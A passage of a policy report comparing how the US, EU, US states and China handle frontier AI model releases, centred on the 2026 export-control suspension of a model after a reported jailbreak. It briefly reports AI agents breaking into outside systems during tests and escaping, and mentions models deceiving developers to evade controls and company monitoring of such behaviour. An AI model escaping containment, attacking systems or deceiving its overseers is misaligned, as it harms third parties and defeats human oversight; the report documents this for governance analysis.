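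William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, had expected this kind of outcome. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he predicted that better defences and more testing would probably satisfy the government, but warned that no technical fix is permanent. If he is right, the next jailbreak could reopen the dispute. In July, Kessler reminded companies that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

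### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 of the 30 days between its launch and the general release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic might have expected to gain the most customers from a new model during those weeks. The company has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost.

Customers had quickly built Fable 5 into their work. Legion, which makes legal software, claimed in its lawsuit that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion had reason to emphasise the harm because it was seeking a court order, but others had similar complaints. A researcher told Ynet, in *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, that the model had noticeably sped up her work in the day and a half she had used it. She objected most to losing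 it without warning or any timetable for its return.

Businesses also had to consider whether they could rely on future American models. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Axios that customers would expect OpenAI's and Google's models to face the same risk of sudden cutoff (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). A sensible response is to keep a second supplier, which costs money even if no government issues another order.

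That second supplier might be Chinese. The five senators wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors may have had other reasons to buy the shares, so the rise does not measure how many customers switched. Reinsch gave older examples of the same danger, including night vision equipment and commercial satellites. Strict American controls on these products encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatile policy also undercut efforts to govern AI internationally.

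Security teams also lost a useful tool, and the stricter classifier made Fable 5 less helpful to them after the model returned. If Sacks was right about the danger, the suspension kept attackers from using a serious weakness for 18 days. If Anthropic was right, the benefit was very small, because attackers could have used other models throughout.

### The questions developers had asked in 2024

The Fable 5 case involved a different government and a legal order, but most of the questions developers had put to the UK in February 2024 were still unanswered when Lutnick's letter arrived.

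| Question | Answer before 12 June 2026 | How the two sides settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests count? | Anthropic knew that US and British officials were testing the safeguards, but no rule covered a report from another company | Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's report together |
| How serious must a finding be? | No public threshold | Lutnick decided that the safeguards were adequate, without publishing a standard |
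| What happens after a bad result? | Nothing specific to AI models | Commerce required a licence, and Anthropic shut the models down |
| How long does the developer have to respond? | No set period | The order took effect immediately, and talks lasted 18 days |
| How does a model return? | A licence application, with no published criteria for an AI model | Lutnick issued two further letters |

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who criticized the order for not being based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. The president had signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models only ten days earlier, and officials had probably not finished the benchmark it called for.

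Anthropic's testers had told it that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models, and Anthropic had warned publicly that people would find some jailbreaks. It therefore considered a narrow jailbreak normal after a launch, but the government treated this one as grounds for an emergency order. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. That prediction is plausible if any narrow jailbreak is enough to justify an order, but Sacks described this jailbreak as far more serious than a narrow one.

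A deadline for testing before release would not have prevented the suspension. Even if the government had promised to finish its review within 30 days and had approved Fable 5 on 8 June, Amazon's warning could still have reached officials after the launch on 9 June, and Lutnick would have had the same powers. More outside testers with early access might have found the weakness sooner, but they could not have found every weakness before the launch.

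Anthropic needed a procedure for handling findings about a model already in use. It would have had to specify what evidence justifies an immediate shutdown, how quickly officials must share that evidence with the developer, and when they must review their decision. Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice" and set no date for a review.

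## The United States review framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government order that took Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It created a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order limits how long the government may have a model, but it doesn't say what should happen if officials find a risk. Officials completed a more detailed framework in August and decided not to publish it.

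### The steps in section 3

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Officials first had to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", the same words the UK government used in February 2024 when companies asked about feedback.

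A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The order provides no way to appeal, and a developer that disagreed might not be allowed to see the classified evidence.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and limit who can see the model. The 30 days come before the planned release "to other trusted partners", not before the public release. Trusted partners are organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get a model early so they can use it to strengthen their defences.

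Suppose a developer plans to release its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have access from 1 September, 30 days before the partner release and 61 days before the public launch. Press accounts often shorten the rule to 30 days before release, which makes the process sound quicker than it may be. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer cannot work out a public launch date from it. It also doesn't specify how to count the 30 days for a company that skips the partner stage.

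The order limits access to 30 days but does not require officials to reach a conclusion by then, and it sets no default outcome if they don't. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could legally go ahead with the release. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it if officials asked for more time.

The developer and the government then "collaborate" on choosing the trusted partners, but the order doesn't give either side the final word. It therefore would not have settled whether the government approves the first customers or is only told who they are, a question left open by the staged release of GPT-5.6 later that month.

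Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The White House repeated this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The clause gives developers limited protection because it applies only to powers claimed under section 3. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department could require an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the text.

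Section 3 does not specify what happens after a bad result. A designation leads only to government access and a choice of partners, so it does not mean the model failed. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order seems to treat a model that is very good at hacking mainly as something defenders should get first. That is a sensible use of a capability finding, but it gives a developer no guidance on a safeguard finding, such as a universal jailbreak discovered on day 25.

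### The draft withdrawn in May

An earlier draft, which the White House withdrew in May, reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days.

If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for only seven weeks, a 90-day review could outlast its lead. The developer might run its own final tests during part of the review, but early results would become less reliable as the model changed. Ninety days would give testers time for human uplift studies, a repair and a retest. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which would leave almost no time for a fix in a 30-day review.

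Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of records that the government has refused to release. One is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two texts in full. According to the index, the draft includes a discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authorities. This suggests that shortly before the signing, officials were still working out what the government had the power to do.

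### What is known about the August framework

In late July, developers still did not know how the review would work or which models it would cover. It was also unclear whether the process would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A White House official then said the framework had met its 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

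On 4 August, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. The administration told them it would not publish the arrangement.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's terms comes from unnamed people familiar with the briefing. They said it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if the models are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer could therefore be unsure whether the framework covers its next model.

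Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close as possible to the one they will launch. This should make the results more relevant to the finished product, but testers may find a problem when the developer has little time left to fix it. A group of officials from across the administration runs the review, rather than a single agency.

The government reportedly wants models under review kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employee access. Nolan reads these limits as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, they would address the risk that a company uses a dangerous model internally before checks are finished. They could also slow repairs, since engineers need to work with a model to fix its safeguards. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the limits apply to every copy of the model or only to the one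 officials are testing.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Politico's sources said the review would cover only top-tier American products and exempt lower-cost software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Testing before release is most useful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies from other people's computers. A developer can switch off a closed model or update its filters after a bad finding, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The models that seem to be excluded include the Chinese ones that worry Washington, although a voluntary American process would have had little influence over their developers.

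The government has not published a list of participants. Agreeing to the arrangement at a briefing does not commit a company to submit any particular model. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders could not check whether companies must disclose their participation or report what the testers found.

### The dispute over secrecy

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories, while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out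 of the preview.

The large companies know what officials want to see and when, so they can plan a launch around it. They could also benefit if their customers come to prefer "government-approved" models, which would hurt a competitor that doesn't know how to get its model reviewed. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a process they know little about.

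However, small developers whose models are exempt avoid up to 30 days of review, which could help them catch up. The secrecy would mostly disadvantage companies that are approaching the threshold or selling to customers who want a reviewed model. Nobody has published evidence that a company has lost business because of it, so the disadvantage is plausible but unproven.

Other critics focused on public trust. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that because of the secrecy, people may suspect favouritism when officials clear a model and a political grudge when they object to one. The article accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay classified, but argues that the government should publish the definitions and the criteria for judging a model.

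The White House did not give Semafor a reason for the secrecy in August. It later argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. Its spokesperson added that the government would not "broadcast them to everyone" just because some things were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A Semafor columnist argued that the government does not yet have much of a safety test to hide, and that the process is mainly valuable for giving it an early look at what is coming. Officials would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace.

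These reasons are strongest for the test questions and the threshold score, which a developer could train a model to beat and an attacker could study. They are much weaker for the procedure, because the White House published the 30-day limit and the designation process in June, and a rule about who tells a developer what and when would not reveal how to attack a computer network.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued four agencies to obtain them, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science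 and Technology Policy, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request for the framework itself, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused that request too. It withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and said it could not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

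The refusal revealed that the framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July and is seven pages long. Bot Mutiny reports that the government based the refusal on three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The last exemption usually covers advice that officials give before a decision, so it fits a draft order better than a finished framework that officials had already shown to companies. Protect Democracy could raise that point in court.

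### A smaller role for CAISI

The June order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had been the industry's main point of contact for testing. The Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent agency NIST, is consulted on the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about a designation.

CAISI may still carry out much of the testing. It has its own agreements with the developers, and the order allows other agencies to help. But even if CAISI's staff tested a model and told the developer they were satisfied, the NSA director could still designate the model using a classified benchmark that CAISI doesn't control.

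Representative Lori Trahan objected to putting this work inside the security agencies, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create a civilian-led federal framework. The NSA is better placed to judge hacking ability because it employs people who do such work. It is less clear why a company should also have to deal with an intelligence agency about its launch date.

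### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Some commentators use only the accord's subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) makes clear that both names refer to the same agreement.

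Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
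4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers what companies find in their own models, rather than what government testers find. The board committee must see that the company fixes any bad result, but the accord sets no deadline for the fix and does not require the company to delay a launch in the meantime. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from government scrutiny of models in June to self-policing in September.

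The accord could still have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that breaks a public promise. The paper praises the agreement's flexibility but complains that it leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene. Developers made a similar complaint to the British government in 2024, but this time the government in question, that of the United States, had already shut down a product.

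After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The published list includes these deadlines for building the system of checks, but none for dealing with a risk that the checks uncover.

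Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to do its work, which would end around mid-February 2027 if the count began at its first meeting. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

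Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the task force's committee on reporting and response. His role includes developing a way for laboratories to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of jailbreaks, hacks and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The charter reportedly also proposes studying whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

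A standard way to report jailbreaks might have helped in June, when Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the government through conversations with senior officials. But the published description covers only what companies must tell the government. Anthropic had complained about what the government tells companies, because it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak before it had to act.

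### Export controls as the remaining threat

The day after the task force's first meeting, Michael told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He also mentioned Justice Department enforcement. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible tool. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* described his remarks as a vow to use a range of executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government.

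Emil Michael used the Fable 5 case as proof that the government would act. He said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned it was jailbroken, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). David Sacks had also said that the controls followed a refusal. Both men speak for the government's side of a disputed event, so their agreement only modestly supports the claim that Anthropic refused.

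Michael's remarks describe a consequence that the order does not mention. A developer breaks no rule in the framework by declining to submit a model or by launching it against officials' advice, but it then risks an export order under a separate law. That export order could arrive within hours and need not refer to any test result. The risk depends on whether officials think the company is cooperating, and the government has not published a definition of cooperation either. A cautious developer will probably agree to requests it believes are unjustified, as OpenAI's acceptance of the limits on GPT-5.6 suggests.

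### How the framework answers the questions of February 2024

The table compares the order with what developers had asked the UK government two years earlier. The last column includes unconfirmed reports about the August framework.

| Question | Answer in the June order | What later documents and reports add |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests will the government run? | A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Reports say the review covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, without clear definitions |
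| How long will the tests take? | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners, with no deadline for a decision | Reports repeat the 30 days but give no time for a fix or a retest |
| How will a developer learn the results? | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Nothing public |
| What happens if a test finds a risk? | No stated consequence, and no authority for a mandatory licence | The accord commits companies to fix problems found by their own checks, and officials say they could use export controls against companies that do not cooperate |

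## Laws that fix consequences and deadlines in advance

Executive Order 14409 limits how long US officials may have a model but doesn't specify what happens after a bad test result. The European Union's AI Act lists what the European Commission can do about a risky model, up to a recall, but leaves most of the timing open. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but developers still decide when to launch. In China, a regulator must clear a public AI service before it launches.

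### A case under the EU AI Act

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model in Europe. If training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

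Suppose the Commission's AI Office suspects that a new model gives hackers strong help and has weak safeguards. The Office could start with a "structured dialogue", the Act's term for talks with the provider about its tests and safeguards. It can hold these talks before it requests information, evaluates the model or asks the provider to take measures, but it doesn't have to.

Under Article 91, the Commission can then ask for the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline for the reply, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

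If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. When the Office requests access to a model, it must explain why and set a deadline for providing that access.

The Commission adopted detailed rules for these cases on 20 July 2026, in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. British officials gave up on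 getting the weights in 2023 and had to negotiate over logs, whereas the Commission can demand the weights and an end to such logging by formal decision.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint private testing organisations, since many of them work for developers. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

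After these steps, the Commission can ask for three kinds of measures under Article 93:

- The provider takes steps to meet its legal obligations.
- The provider reduces a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
- The provider restricts the model's availability, withdraws it from the market or recalls it.

The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern only when it requests risk reduction. A withdrawal or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could in principle request one without having tested the model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately.

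If the provider offers during the talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter. Anthropic's commitments to the US government in June 2026 ended its dispute in a similar way, but nobody published what would happen if the company broke them. In the EU, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments.

Under Article 101, a provider that refuses a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The same limit applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently withholds information or refuses access. A rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model,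 but it would then risk another case.

The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. This is the closest EU law comes to blocking a launch, but the Commission first needs evidence that the provider appears to have broken the Act. A test showing that a model has a dangerous capability, such as being very good at hacking, might not be enough, since the provider can still have met all its obligations.

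A provider could challenge such an order on the ground that Articles 91 to 94 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Act authorised the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and proceedings, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft regulation as creating no new substantive obligations. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only specifies how to do so in an emergency.

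### The provider's rights, and the missing deadlines

Article 94 gives providers the rights that companies have under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, send the decision without delay, and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. They must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they decide. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

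Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the US order about Fable 5. The Commission could also have acted within hours if it considered the danger urgent, but it would still have had to give the company written grounds and a prompt review.

Fining a provider involves more steps. The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then ask to see the Commission's file. Normally, only outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider has named to the Commission can read the confidential documents without redactions. This could handicap the provider in a dispute about a jailbreak, because its own engineers, who know the model best, would see only the redacted version.

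The provider can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the Court of Justice of the European Union, as Recital 169 confirms. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Bringing a case doesn't suspend the decision, although the court can order a suspension.

| Step | Time for the provider | Time limit for the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None set | None |
| Information request | Set in each request | None for assessing the reply |
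| Evaluation | Set in each request for access | None for finishing the evaluation |
| Request to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | At least 10 working days to respond first, except in urgent cases | None |
| Urgent interim measure | A hearing as soon as possible afterwards | A "prompt" review, with no number of days |
| Fine | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings | Five years after the conduct ended, and normally no more than 10 if the investigation restarts the clock |

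Nearly all the fixed periods protect the provider's right to answer. A provider can also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. But a company cannot work out when an evaluation of its model will end, which was one of the things developers wanted the British government to tell them in 2024.

### What the Code of Practice requires around a release

The Act leaves many details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign the Code, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can use it to show that they comply with the law. Other providers have to show this in another way.

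Under the chapter on safety and security, a provider decides in advance which levels of systemic risk it will accept, with a margin for error. If a model's risk turns out to be higher than those levels, the provider should not release the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. The provider sets the levels and judges its own results, but it has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

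The provider must give the AI Office a model report that describes the tests, the remaining risks, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may submit a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. Neither deadline gives officials time to study the report before the launch.

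The Code also requires providers to use independent external evaluators. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and providers that looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Its guideline for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, or four weeks, so evaluators would need the model by 3 September for a launch on 1 October 2026.

The Code has much firmer deadlines for serious incidents, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

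| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A jailbreak that a tester finds before release and nobody has used to cause harm belongs in the model report, and would not normally trigger any of these deadlines.

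### How far the Commission has gone since August 2026

The AI Office could use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers before the Office, so the earlier date is probably right. One set of requests, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The other covered security, external evaluations and how companies monitor models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

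These requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in "extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

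In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). The Office wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

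The Commission may open formal proceedings next. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

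The companies may have a defence, because the incidents happened during testing and some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but said they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents may also show that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. This would fit the duty in Article 55 of the Act to deal with systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it.

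If the official is right, a dangerous result from a test before release doesn't involve the Commission as long as it stays inside the laboratory, and the provider decides what to do about it. If the duty to assess risks instead covers all of development, the Commission could ask what a company did about a bad result months before the launch.

The case also shows that the ordinary procedure can be slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission was still reading its answers more than four months later. Lutnick's order took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. This comparison overstates the American system's advantage in speed, because Fable 5 was in public use, while the European questions concerned incidents that had ended. The Commission's power to order interim measures is a closer equivalent to Lutnick's order. The Commission said it had sent only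 information requests, so it had not used that power against either company.

A customer's complaint may also lead to a case against a provider. Companies that build products on another company's model can report suspected violations to the Commission, which opened a complaints channel for them on 31 July (2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

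New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have tied a bad test result directly to a consequence, but developers would have had to guess what a court considered unreasonable. The amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

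| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Required by the time of release | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
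| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to block a launch | None | None |

In California, a bad test result has legal consequences mainly when the developer breaks its own promises, so a developer that promises little faces less legal risk. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under a policy of this kind, and SB 53 makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon such a policy just before a launch.

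The penalty is also small for these companies. For a developer large enough for the main duties to apply, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The state can fine a company for each violation, but a developer that expects a new model to earn billions would probably worry more about the publicity than the fines.

Under California law, a dangerous capability or jailbreak found in testing is not by itself a critical safety incident. The definition covers events such as a catastrophic harm that has occurred, or an injury after a developer lost control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

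In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised SB 53 for lacking any emergency power. If officials learned from a company's reports that a catastrophe was about to happen, the law would give them no new authority to stop it. ARI was arguing about a national law, which would need such a power more than a state law does.

Supporters of SB 53 see its main purpose as gathering evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explained the reasoning in more detail. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies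 design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it.

The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step. It says California still needs to increase the number of organisations that can evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Officials were still making basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first. The report is mainly a guide to those choices, so it offers little evidence yet that the law has changed a launch.

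After writing their parts, several contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and another works for Anthropic. Their practical knowledge is useful, but a reader looking for a sceptical view of SB 53 will need other sources too.

Illinois has adopted a similar framework, SB 315. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say California's law inspired those in New York and Illinois. SB 315 therefore belongs with the laws that rely on disclosure and checking rather than those that require approval before a model is released.

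### China's filing system

Companies usually have to wait for a regulator before they can offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because companies don't launch publicly until they have a filing number.

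The company first tests the service itself or pays someone else to. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can also test the service, and the national office then does its own check. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list.

A technical standard that Chinese officials published in 2024 sets unusually exact pass marks. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers can run these tests months ahead and predict fairly accurately whether their service will pass. Companies wanted this kind of clarity from the UK in 2024.

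Much of the standard deals with different risks from the ones British and American testers focus on. It covers political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, with little on whether a model could help an expert build a weapon. Pass marks are easier to write for the subjects it covers most, because reviewers can judge an answer by reading it, whereas testing whether a model can break into a company network requires testers to build one.

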